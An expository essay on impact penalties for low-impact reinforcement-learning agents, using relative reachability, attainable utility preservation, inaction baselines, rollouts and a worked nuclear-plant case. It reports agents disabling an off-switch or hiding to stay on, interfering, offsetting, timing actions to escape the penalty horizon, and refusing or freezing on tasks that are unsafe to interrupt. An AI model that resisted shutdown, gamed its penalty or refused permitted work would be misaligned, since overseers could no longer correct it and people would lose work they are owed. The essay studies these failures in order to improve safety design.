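# Low-impact agents and tasks that go wrong if the agent is switched off partway

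## Impact penalties and the comparison with doing nothing

A low-impact agent is an AI agent that loses reward in proportion to how much it changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed such agents as a safeguard against badly written goals. The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function (a rule that gives the agent's behaviour a numerical score) and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the highest total score over time. If the designer leaves something important out of the reward function, the penalty for changing the world should limit the damage.

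Reward functions usually leave out some of what the designer cares about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The reward function does not mention the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that route is even slightly quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and each would need its own penalty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a suite of small test environments, describes writing out all such constraints as labour-intensive and brittle.

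Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that the list also has to grow as the system becomes more powerful and can affect more things. A clause against killing people soon needs another about imprisoning them and another about their happiness. Instead of writing such a list, they propose giving the system a general reason to change little. An agent with the goal of making paperclips would then make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone.

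Probably no one can define "little impact" without saying something about what people value. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who wrote much of the work below, said on the podcast AXRP that a measure of impact with no information about human preferences would probably not be useful. She argues that a rough heuristic for impact may still be easier to specify than human values as a whole, and that it could rule out catastrophes.

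### The penalised reward

Most proposals have the same form. In the notation of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each time step $t$

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the ordinary task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, where a state is a full description of the world at one moment. The action leads to state $s_{t+1}$, which the designer compares with a real or hypothetical baseline state, $s'_{t+1}$. The deviation measure $d$ gives the difference between the two as a number, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of difference. Everything after the minus sign is the impact penalty.

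A penalty is more flexible than a ban on all irreversible acts. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a vase, which an agent can avoid breaking by taking slightly longer to cross a room, with eggs, which it must break to make an omelette. A ban would rule out the omelette however much the designer wanted it. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the reward for saving a few seconds, but the agent still gains by making the omelette.

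Choosing $\beta$ well is hard. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, but a designer outside the laboratory has no such measure. The common practice is to start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this can jump straight from a value that produces inaction to one that produces unsafe behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein also put an upper bound on the task reward, because otherwise the agent could accept a very large penalty in exchange for a still larger gain.

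The common baselines depend on a special action called the no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as the agent being off for one time step. A comparison with doing nothing is therefore also a comparison with being switched off. In a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, the programmer supplies a "stay put" move. Krakovna conceded on the AXRP podcast that doing nothing is much less well defined in the real world. Armstrong and Levinstein had avoided the no-op by comparing with a world in which the AI never came on. They imagined the start signal passing through a noisy wire with a tiny chance of failure, so that the probability of each future, given that the AI stayed off, is meaningful.

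### Measuring the difference

The most obvious deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that it takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, a state ten steps away about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach again has 0. If $\gamma_r$ is exactly 1, the number of steps stops mattering and only permanent losses count.

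One can then set the penalty at $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the unreachability of the baseline. But every irreversible act then receives the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box to the right left it movable, while pushing it down wedged it permanently in a corner, but the agent could not restore the exact original position after either push. Both pushes therefore received a penalty of 1, and the agent took the shorter route and wedged the box.

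Relative reachability solves this by looking at all states instead of one:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \ell(s), \qquad \ell(s) = \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\big)$$

The penalty is the average of the loss $\ell(s)$ over all $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states, where $\ell(s)$ is any reduction in how easily the agent can reach $s$ from its current state compared with the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner puts many more states out of reach than moving it one square to the right, so it gets a larger penalty, and in the experiment the agent took the longer, safer route.

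Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The agent does not pursue them, but it keeps track of how well it could. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did whatever was best for $R_i$. With $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty is

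$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

This adds up, over all the auxiliary goals, how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve them. Turner and colleagues divide the sum by a scaling term, for instance the total $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ that the agent could attain after doing nothing, and subtract the result from the task reward with a weight $\lambda$, which does the work of $\beta$:

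$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)}\cdot\text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

Breaking a vase adds to this sum because it interferes with every goal that involves the vase. Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. This is plausible, but results from gridworlds are weak evidence for it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the formula with a designated "baseline action" in place of the no-op.

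Relative reachability and AUP also treat gains differently. Relative reachability is a decrease-only measure. Its $\max(0, \cdot)$ discards gains, so it penalizes the agent only for losing options. AUP is symmetric. It takes an absolute value, so it penalizes the agent for any change in what it can achieve. This choice is independent of the rest of the formulas, and Krakovna and colleagues tested both a symmetric relative reachability and a decrease-only AUP.

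Turner and colleagues argue for penalizing an agent's gains in capability as well as its losses. They give the example of an agent that expects people to switch it off if it does nothing. By hiding, it stays on and keeps its ability to achieve almost any goal, whereas an agent that is off can achieve none. Hiding is therefore a gain compared with doing nothing, and a measure that penalizes only losses would not penalize it. Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing gains as well as losses also discourages changes that people would welcome.

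### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works as long as the agent is the only source of change. If other things also change the world, the agent is penalized for those changes as if it had caused them.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the result with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats it when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent is rewarded for getting to a goal square elsewhere, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. The sushi is uneaten in the starting state. Once the human eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state with an uneaten dish, and an agent with a starting-state baseline is penalised for the loss. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the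 sushi off the belt before the human eats it. This is called interference, which means preventing changes that the agent did not cause and that are unrelated to its task. Agents that used this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired, which was worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty.

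Plain unreachability did not produce interference, but Krakovna described this on AXRP as an artefact of the gridworld. The belt keeps moving, so the agent can never restore the starting state, and the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test that does not depend on such details. The test sets the task reward to zero and fixes a default policy, such as always taking the no-op. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some other policy then earns more than the default from the initial state.

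The initial inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start, removes the incentive in the restaurant. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. With this baseline, the agent came close to the best possible score under every penalty.

A second conveyor belt example exposed a different fault. This belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The designer wants the agent to do this and then stay put. But the baseline is the world where the agent never acted, and in that world the vase breaks. Rescuing the vase therefore makes the world differ from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step until the 20-step episode ends. Since it has already earned the 50 points, the agent does best by putting the vase back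 on the belt and letting it break. This is called offsetting, which means undoing the effects of one's own actions to return to the baseline.

The strength of the incentive to offset also depends on the deviation measure. With the initial inaction baseline, all the symmetric penalties led to offsetting, as did the decrease-only form of discounted relative reachability. The undiscounted decrease-only version did not, because an agent that takes a vase off the belt can always put it back. No state becomes unreachable, so the agent has no penalty to avoid.

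To deal with offsetting, Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The AUP formula already contains this baseline, because $Q_i(s,a)$ and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ both start from the agent's current state. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent is penalized for putting it back but not for doing nothing. Each change is penalized only once, when the agent makes it. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this baseline in a revision of their paper, and every penalty that used it worked well on both belts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses the stepwise baseline, because it never penalizes the same action twice and doesn't penalize inaction.

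By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gone back to recommending the initial inaction baseline, because people want some kinds of offsetting. For example, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, once the door is open, the robot's actions are compared with leaving it open, so the robot gains nothing by closing it. Krakovna and colleagues would prevent unwanted offsetting through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact instead of once for rescuing it. Lindner and colleagues reply that an agent that keeps receiving reward after its task is done has a new reason to resist being shut down, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

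### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline can also miss damage, because it compares two worlds that differ by a single action, and many effects take longer than one step to appear. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end and breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact in both worlds, so the measured damage is small. When the vase breaks, the baseline starts from a state in which it is already on the belt, so doing nothing also ends in a broken vase. An agent could likewise drop a vase from a high-rise building and avoid the penalty for breaking it.

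Inaction rollouts close much of this gap. A rollout is a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given moment on. The agent's model of the world runs two of them, one from the state after the action and one from the state after a no-op, and the deviation measure compares the futures instead of the present. The vase breaks in the first simulation and survives in the second, so the charge falls on the act of putting it on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the branches at one later point; their agents simulate the action and then no-ops up to time step 9. That misses anything which happens afterwards, so Krakovna and colleagues use a discounted average over all later steps:

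$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big)$$

Here $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ consecutive no-ops, and $V_x$ is whatever the deviation measure tracks, such as the reachability of a state $x$ or the reward attainable under an auxiliary goal. The penalty compares this average for the actual state with the same average for the baseline.

Using rollouts can change the penalty a lot. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps, with "remain on" as the only auxiliary goal. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is 1, because an agent that does nothing at that step could still disable the switch at the next one, and so appears to have lost almost nothing. Measured against actual shutdown, the penalty is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is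 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. At the default settings in those experiments, the AUP agent without rollouts disabled the switch and the one with rollouts did not.

But the rollout rests on the assumption that the agent takes one action and then stops. That is a sensible way to find out what an action does to a vase on a belt. When an action is safe only because of the one after it, though, the simulation counts harm that the agent would have prevented. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where the agent can take off but can't prepare its landing in the rollout. Similarly, the robot at the front door gets the full penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it is about to close the door before the wind can break the vase.

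The other branch of the comparison, in which the agent does nothing, can also go wrong. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that suddenly ceasing to act may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) extend this concern to any task that needs a sequence of actions and is harmful to interrupt suddenly, such as steering a car through a bend.

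Some tasks, such as driving a car or starting a nuclear plant whose safety systems are unfinished, cause harm if the agent stops partway. The penalty for each action is calculated as though the agent were about to stop, so it can keep the agent from starting such a task or from finishing one it has begun. One response is to accept this restriction and treat a plan that is dangerous to interrupt as high-impact. Another is to replace "doing nothing" with a safer default. A third is to judge each step together with the steps the agent will take after it.

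## How the penalty blocks a task that must be finished

Adam Gleave, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, suggested a test for this problem, and his fellow student Daniel Filan published it in a collection of test cases for impact penalties. An agent tasked with building a working nuclear power plant has built most of it. The plant will soon start running, but its safety features are missing. If the agent does no more work, the plant will release dangerous radiation into the surrounding area. The agent can either add the safety features or do nothing.

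The agent should add them. But adding them changes the surrounding area enormously compared with doing nothing, and a penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline grows with that difference, so the agent may score better by letting the radiation escape. According to Filan, an agent that fails the test has two wider defects. It will not prevent harm from its own earlier actions if it learns of the harm only afterwards, and it cannot carry out a task that would become impossible if someone disabled it partway through. Gleave wanted to check that the measured impact of a job does not depend too much on the order in which the agent does the work.

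### The sum of the jumps

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the land around the site is worth 10 with no plant, 9 with a safe plant and 0 after a meltdown. The agent earns a reward of 5 for a finished, safe plant, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The agent first starts the reactor and then adds the safety systems. Adding the safety systems first would avoid the problem, where that is possible.

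Let $V_k$ be the value of the land if the agent stops for good after $k$ steps. If it never begins, the land keeps its original value, so $V_0 = 10$. If it stops after starting the reactor, the reactor melts down and $V_1 = 0$. If it completes both steps, $V_2 = 9$.

A stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts compares stopping right after each step with stopping right before it. Over a plan of $n$ steps, the total penalty is

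$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{n} f(V_{k-1} - V_k)$$

where $f(x) = |x|$ for a symmetric measure and $f(x) = \max(0, x)$ for a decrease-only measure. Starting the reactor takes the value from 10 to 0, which costs 10 under both measures. Adding the safety systems takes it from 0 to 9. The symmetric measure counts this as another change of 9, while the decrease-only measure ignores it because it is a gain. The totals are 19 and 10. Comparing only the end with the beginning, the finished plant with the empty land, gives a penalty of 1.

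If the agent built the plant, its reward of 5 minus the penalty would be −14 with the symmetric measure, −5 with the decrease-only measure and 4 with the end-to-end comparison. Doing nothing scores 0, so only the agent with the end-to-end comparison builds the plant.

The stepwise total can never be smaller than the end-to-end change. For the symmetric measure, this is the triangle inequality:

$$|V_0 - V_n| = \left|\sum_{k=1}^{n} (V_{k-1} - V_k)\right| \le \sum_{k=1}^{n} |V_{k-1} - V_k|$$

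The same holds for the decrease-only measure, because $\max(0, x + y)$ is never more than $\max(0, x) + \max(0, y)$. The two sides are equal if the value moves in only one direction. For example, a plan that ruins a little more land at each step gets the same penalty whether we add up the penalties for each step or penalize only the final result.

The two measures differ when the value falls and then recovers, because a decrease-only measure counts only the fall, while a symmetric measure also counts the recovery. If $D$ is the sum of all the falls, the symmetric total is $2D - (V_0 - V_n)$, which in the example is $2 \times 10 - 1 = 19$. A symmetric measure therefore penalizes a plan with a deep dip and a nearly full recovery about twice as much as a decrease-only measure does.

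Alexander Turner's first version of AUP, from 2018, contains this sum. The agent considers a plan of several actions and calculates a penalty for each. For the $k$th action, it simulates two histories. In one, it follows the plan up to but not including that action and then does nothing until the plan would have ended. In the other, it also takes the $k$th action before it stops. It then works out how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal $u$ from that point on. If $V^u_k$ is the result for goal $u$ after $k$ steps of the plan and then inaction, the penalty for the $k$th action is

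$$\sum_u w_u \left|V^u_{k-1} - V^u_k\right|$$

where $w_u$ is a weight that is smaller for more complicated goals. Turner's example is a plan to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. The penalty for opening the door compares three steps of inaction with opening the door and then two steps of inaction. The penalty for walking compares that second history with opening the door, walking and then one step of inaction. Each comparison starts from the history that the previous one ended with, so adding them up gives the sum of the jumps for every auxiliary goal. Turner also suggested an immediate penalty, measured right after each action, and taking the larger of the two, which can only raise the total.

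Turner then divided the total by an impact budget, which is a whole number $N$ times the impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. Since the task utility in this version lies between 0 and 1, the agent never chooses a plan whose total penalty exceeds the budget. If every auxiliary goal follows the value of the land, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then the plant has values of 1, 0 and 0.9 and a total penalty of 1.9. The agent would build the plant in this order only if the budget were larger than that. But Turner also proved that the penalty for a single action is at most 1, so no single action, however destructive, could use up a budget large enough to allow the plant.

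### Refusal, freezing and hidden harm

The dip in the middle of the plan can make an agent refuse the task or stop halfway through it, or it can let the agent cause other damage without penalty.

With both measures, the agent predicts that the total penalty will exceed the reward, so it never begins. It does no damage, but it also cannot do many ordinary jobs. For example, a surgeon's first incision is like starting the reactor, because stopping there would leave the patient much worse off. Turner listed as an open question whether another formulation could allow plans that have a high-impact beginning but a low impact overall.

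Freezing happens when the agent is already at the midpoint. An agent that foresaw the dip would not have gone there, but an agent might get there by starting the reactor before learning that the cooling system was faulty, or by taking over a half-built plant from a human crew. Gleave's test describes this situation. The land ends up worth 0 if the agent does nothing and 9 if it adds the safety systems. Under the symmetric measure, preventing the meltdown brings a penalty of 9 and a reward of 5, for a net score of −4. The agent scores higher by doing nothing, so the reactor melts down.

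An agent with the decrease-only measure still carries out the rescue. The rescue counts as a gain, so it incurs no penalty, and the agent gets its 5 points. With relative reachability the penalty may not be exactly zero, since that measure averages over all possible states, including some in which the reactor has melted down, and the safety systems make those states harder to reach. But this loss should be small compared with the loss of all the states that a meltdown would rule out.

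Freezing becomes more dangerous if the designer has also made a mistake in the reward. Suppose the designer forgets about safety and gives the 5 points as soon as the reactor produces electricity. With the symmetric measure and a weight of 0.4, starting the reactor brings a reward of 5 and a penalty of 4, so the agent starts it. Adding the safety systems would then bring a further penalty of 3.6 and no reward, so the agent leaves them out. An agent with no penalty would be indifferent about adding them, so the penalty has created a reason to let the reactor melt down. An agent with the end-to-end comparison would score 1 for starting the reactor and stopping, but 4.6 for finishing the plant, so it would finish.

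The third failure is that the penalty misses harm when the baseline is a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The car is wrecked in both simulated futures, with or without the spill, so the spill makes no measurable difference.

The plant has the same gap between its two steps. Suppose the agent starts the reactor, burns down a neighbouring farm worth 3 because it is in the way, and then adds the safety systems. The land ends up worth 6 instead of 9, and the values along the way are 10, 0, 0 and 6. Burning the farm incurs no penalty, because a meltdown would have destroyed it anyway.

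With the decrease-only measure, the total penalty stays at 10, so the damage adds nothing to it. With the symmetric measure, the total falls from 19 to 16, because the agent has less land left to save and the final recovery is smaller. An agent with a symmetric measure therefore has an incentive to destroy things that it is about to rescue. Krakovna and colleagues make the weaker claim that the damage has no penalty. The end-to-end comparison handles the farm correctly, since its penalty rises from 1 to 4.

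An agent that refuses to start a task never reaches the part where harm is hidden. The danger is greatest when people hand over control partway through, as when a driver gives the wheel to an automated system at full speed, or when the penalty weight is low enough that the agent accepts the initial penalty and starts.

### A lapse, a pause and a permanent stop

The value $V_k$ is based on the agent stopping for good. The penalties researchers have proposed instead use shorter or differently weighted periods of inaction, and the plant can pass or fail depending on which penalty the designer chooses.

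The AUP formula in Turner and colleagues considers only one step of inaction, after which the agent can act again. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to keep the land as valuable as possible, discounting is negligible, and the reactor melts down after 20 idle steps. Starting the reactor reduces the best attainable value from 10 to 9, so the penalty is 1. Once the reactor is running, an agent that skips one step can still add the safety systems at the next. It can therefore attain 9 whether or not it acts now, so adding them incurs no penalty. The total penalty is 1 instead of 19, and the agent builds the plant.

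The result is much worse if the reactor melts down after a single idle step. Starting it still carries a penalty of only 1, since the agent could add the safety systems immediately afterwards. But one idle step between the two actions now causes a meltdown, so adding the safety systems carries a penalty of 9. An agent rewarded for a safe plant will refuse the task, because the total penalty of 10 exceeds the reward of 5. An agent rewarded for producing electricity will start the reactor, receiving the reward of 5 and the penalty of 1, and then let it melt down to avoid the further penalty of 9.

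The off-switch experiment exposed the same weakness in the one-step comparison. Rollouts replace the lapse with a longer pause, which lasts until the end of the plan in Turner's 2018 version and until time step 9 in Turner and colleagues' version. Both versions then measure what the agent could achieve if it started acting again after the pause. A meltdown during the pause counts in full, but a later one does not count at all, because the agent could still resume acting and prevent it.

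Turner and colleagues found that rollout length did not affect their results as long as the rollout covered the relevant interaction. That condition is easy to check in a gridworld where an episode lasts 20 steps, but harder to check for a reactor that might fail after three weeks.

The discounted average that Krakovna and colleagues use has no fixed cut-off. If the reactor melts down after $m$ idle steps, the symmetric total for building the plant works out at

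$$1 + 9\gamma^m + 9\gamma^{m-1}$$

The penalty for a distant meltdown therefore shrinks gradually with the discount factor instead of dropping to zero at a cut-off. The totals below use the symmetric measure and the invented land values, and each row has a different period of inaction.

| Period of inaction | Meltdown after 1 idle step | After 5 idle steps | After 20 idle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
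| One step | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Until time step 9 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Average over all lengths, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 18.1 | 12.2 | 3.3 |
| Average over all lengths, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.8 |
| For ever | 19 | 19 | 19 |

With a reward of 5 and a weight of 1, the agent builds the plant only if the total penalty is below 5. If the reactor takes 20 idle steps to melt down, the agent builds the plant with a discount factor of 0.9 but not with 0.99.

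None of these proposals tests permanent disablement, in which the agent never acts again. AUP cannot easily do so, because an agent that is off has an attainable utility of 0 for every goal. If both simulated histories ended with the agent permanently off, every difference would be 0, whether or not the reactor had melted down.

Turner included a safeguard for one extreme case. If the agent is certain that it will be off by the end of the planning period whatever it does, even the tiny reference action appears to have no long-term impact. The safeguard then gives every action except the no-op a penalty of 1.01. This is more than the agent could gain from its task, so it does nothing.

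In practice, a long pause stands in for disablement. Turner argued that an agent on standby and an agent that is off have a similar influence on the outside world. This seems right for the reactor, which melts down in either case. But the substitution assumes that the agent will be available after the pause to repair any damage done during it. If the damage is slow and only the agent can repair it, a penalty based on a pause will be too small. The land values in the illustration avoid this problem because they describe the land, not the agent's abilities, but someone has to specify what the land is worth.

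### "Beware of Dog"

Turner tested the 2018 version of AUP in several gridworlds, one of which, "Beware of Dog", has a dangerous midpoint. The agent has to reach a goal without running over a moving dog, and it must enter the dog's path to get there. The agent planned ahead using the simulator, and each of its auxiliary goals was to reach one particular board state.

Crossing the dog's path has the same structure as building the plant. If the agent steps into the path and then does nothing, the dog will collide with it. One more step would take the agent out of the way, so the complete crossing harms nobody. But the penalty for stepping into the path includes the collision that would follow if the agent stopped there.

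The agent put off the crossing until near the end of its plan, when it could step into the dog's path without being penalized for what would happen if it then stood still. By then, the simulated pause had so few steps that the dog would not reach the agent before the plan ended.

An early prediction about AUP was that agents would not commit to plans that would have a high impact if the agent stopped partway, even if completing them would not. The result partly supports this. The agent did not give up on the goal, but it avoided every point at which, in its own simulation, stopping would be harmful. Turner saw this behaviour as a strength because it was evidence that someone could safely switch the agent off partway.

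I am wary of that reading because the simulation ends when the plan does. A dog that would reach the agent one step later is not counted, so a late crossing could be as dangerous to interrupt as an early one. Turner raised the related worry that the penalty captures less of an action's long-term impact as the end of the planning period approaches, so agents might wait until then to do things with delayed effects. Similarly, an agent could wait to start its reactor until the meltdown would happen after the plan ends.

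The version of the agent that learned Q-values instead of planning could not compare the results of waiting for more than one step, which Turner described as a limitation of the method. In a later paper by Turner and colleagues, the agent has to reach a goal in a similar gridworld without bumping into a human who paces back and forth. An ordinary agent bumped into the human, but every variant of AUP avoided the human and reached the goal, including the one that tested only one step of waiting.

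So even with rollouts, an agent can sometimes finish a task that requires getting past a moving obstacle. But we can't tell from counts of goals and collisions whether the agents timed their crossings to avoid a harmful pause. None of the paper's five gridworlds has the harder structure of the nuclear plant case, where the agent creates a lasting danger that only its own next action can remove. The evidence that agents would refuse or freeze in that situation comes mostly from the formulas.

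### The penalty weight and the length of a time step

One possible fix is to lower the penalty weight until the agent is willing to build the plant. The next table gives the weights at which this would work in the original example, where the agent earns 5 for a safe plant and the comparison assumes that the agent stops for good. The end-to-end comparison is always with the land as it was before the agent began.

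| Penalty | Total at weight 1 | Agent starts and finishes the plant if the weight is below | Agent finishes a running reactor if the weight is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, symmetric | 19 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Stepwise, decrease-only | 10 | 0.5 | no limit |
| End-to-end | 1 | 5 | no limit |

With a penalty weight between 0.26 and 0.56, an agent using the symmetric measure would refuse to start the plant but would rescue one that someone else had started. Below 0.26, it would also start the plant itself. But a low weight also makes the agent more willing to cause a meltdown for other reasons. For example, it might be able to earn the same 5 points through an unrelated plan that ends in a meltdown. That plan has a penalty of 10, so the weight must be above 0.5 to deter it. No weight both deters the meltdown and permits the safe plant under either stepwise measure, but any weight between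 0.5 and 5 does so under the end-to-end comparison.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. The total penalty for a complete plan includes the penalty for its opening steps, so a plan that passes through a point where stopping would be disastrous never has a smaller penalty than stopping there. If the rewards are equal, any penalty weight that permits the complete plan also permits stopping at that point.

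A designer could raise the reward for the plant instead. With a reward of 50 and a weight of 1, the agent would build the plant even with the symmetric measure and would still turn down a meltdown worth 5. But it would also accept much other damage to earn those 50 points.

Turner and colleagues found a similar conflict in their gridworlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for reaching it is therefore everything the agent could have attained on those auxiliary goals, and after scaling, the reward for success is $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes a task that ends the episode. Yet AUP agents without rollouts left their off-switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, so any weight high enough to stop them from interfering with the switch also stopped them from finishing the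 task.

The penalty also depends on the length of a time step. If "build the plant" is a single action, the value of the land goes from 10 to 9 and the penalty is 1. If starting the reactor and adding the safety systems are separate actions, the symmetric penalty is 19 for the same work. Turner pointed out that, by the triangle inequality, dividing a plan into finer steps can raise the penalty but never lower it. A single reference action still sets the impact budget, so the penalty also rises relative to the budget.

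Finer steps change the totals only if they reveal another reversal. Suppose the agent adds three safety systems one at a time and the values are 10, 0, 3, 6 and 9. The recovery now has three parts, but the symmetric total is still 19. If the agent has to dismantle part of one safety system to install another, the values might be 10, 0, 6, 2 and 9. The symmetric total is then 27 and the decrease-only total is 14.

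Shortening the time step has the opposite effect on a one-step comparison, because it also shortens the lapse. Suppose the reactor melts down half an hour after the agent starts it. If a no-op lasts an hour, a single lapse leads to a meltdown, and adding the safety systems incurs a penalty of 9. If a no-op lasts a minute, the agent can easily make up for the lapse, and adding them incurs none. Similarly, doing nothing on a winding road is probably harmless for a tenth of a second, but not for five seconds. Shortening the time step to give an agent finer control of a car therefore also changes what counts as a safe action.

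Turner later said, tentatively, that he had found a reformulation of the long-term penalty that converges to the same result however the actions are divided up. He had already considered carrying out the whole plan and penalizing the overall difference, but objected that the agent's judgements would be inconsistent over time. In the plant example, the agent first compares the complete plan with doing nothing before it begins. The plan changes the value of the land by 1, so the agent accepts it and starts the reactor. If it then repeats the comparison, doing nothing leads to a value of 0 and finishing leads to a value of 9. The penalty for finishing is therefore 9, and the agent abandons the plan it accepted one step earlier, leaving the reactor running. It can avoid this by always comparing the outcome with the world as it would have been had it never started, but that is the initial inaction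 baseline, which gives the agent an incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

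## Should a low-impact agent refuse tasks it cannot safely leave unfinished?

Turner argued in 2018 that a low-impact agent should refuse tasks it cannot safely leave unfinished. He listed sixteen properties of a good impact penalty. One of them, which he called "shutdown-safe", is that the penalty should be high for any plan that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. By this standard, an agent behaves correctly when it declines to start a reactor whose safety systems are not ready.

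### The case for refusal

Turner's main reason is that people may need to switch the agent off, which is hard if its plans are low-impact only when complete. If a reactor is running without safety systems, its operator can still switch the agent off, but doing so causes a meltdown. If the operator then notices the agent behaving strangely, the least bad choice may be to let it carry on. Turner's later series of posts, *Reframing Impact*, describes a similar problem in which the early actions of agents that accept correction could leave people unable to correct them.

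Plans can also fail when nobody interferes. Suppose the agent needs 20 more steps to make the reactor safe, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. The plan as a whole then has about an 18% chance of failing. Turner asked whether anyone wants to call juggling bombs low-impact if the juggler is good. A perfect performance leaves the world as it was, but a single missed catch could set off a bomb.

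Naiff and Goel add a more general argument for caution. Overestimating an action's impact makes the agent somewhat less useful, but underestimating it may lead the agent to do serious damage, so a designer who is unsure should err on the high side.

The juggling example is persuasive partly because nobody needs the bombs juggled, though, and the juggler can leave them on the ground. A surgeon halfway through an operation also depends on the next step going well, but few people would conclude that surgeons should refuse to operate.

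Turner judged that AUP had all sixteen properties, although he counted anything from "probably true" to "provably true" as a pass. On shutdown-safety, he claimed that switching off an AUP agent should not cause more impact than its budget allows. The sum of the jumps supports him. If $V_k$ is again the value of the world when the agent stops after $k$ steps, then for every $k$

$$|V_0 - V_k| \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} |V_{j-1} - V_j| \;\le\; P$$

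where $P$ is the total penalty for the plan. An agent that keeps $P$ within its budget therefore keeps the harm from stopping within the same budget, whichever step it stops at. The end-to-end comparison gives no such guarantee. It limits only $|V_0 - V_n|$, so the agent can pass through any disaster on the way as long as it expects to come out the other side.

The guarantee holds only for the length of pause that the agent simulates, for the goals that the designer chose to track, and in the agent's own model of the world. If that model does not predict that an idle reactor melts down, every $V_k$ looks harmless and the agent starts the reactor.

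### Turner's change of mind

Turner later added a note to his list saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact penalties, and he referred readers to *Reframing Impact*. He gave no reason in the note. The closest thing to an explanation is in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), which Turner posted under his online name.

In the comments there, Filan asked why Turner did not start from situations in which an AI system might do something undesirable and look for what they have in common. Turner replied that this was mostly a matter of exposition, but that people who discuss test cases before they know what they want tend to blend separate concerns. For example, someone might think that a low-impact agent should do something only because agents that do it are generally safer.

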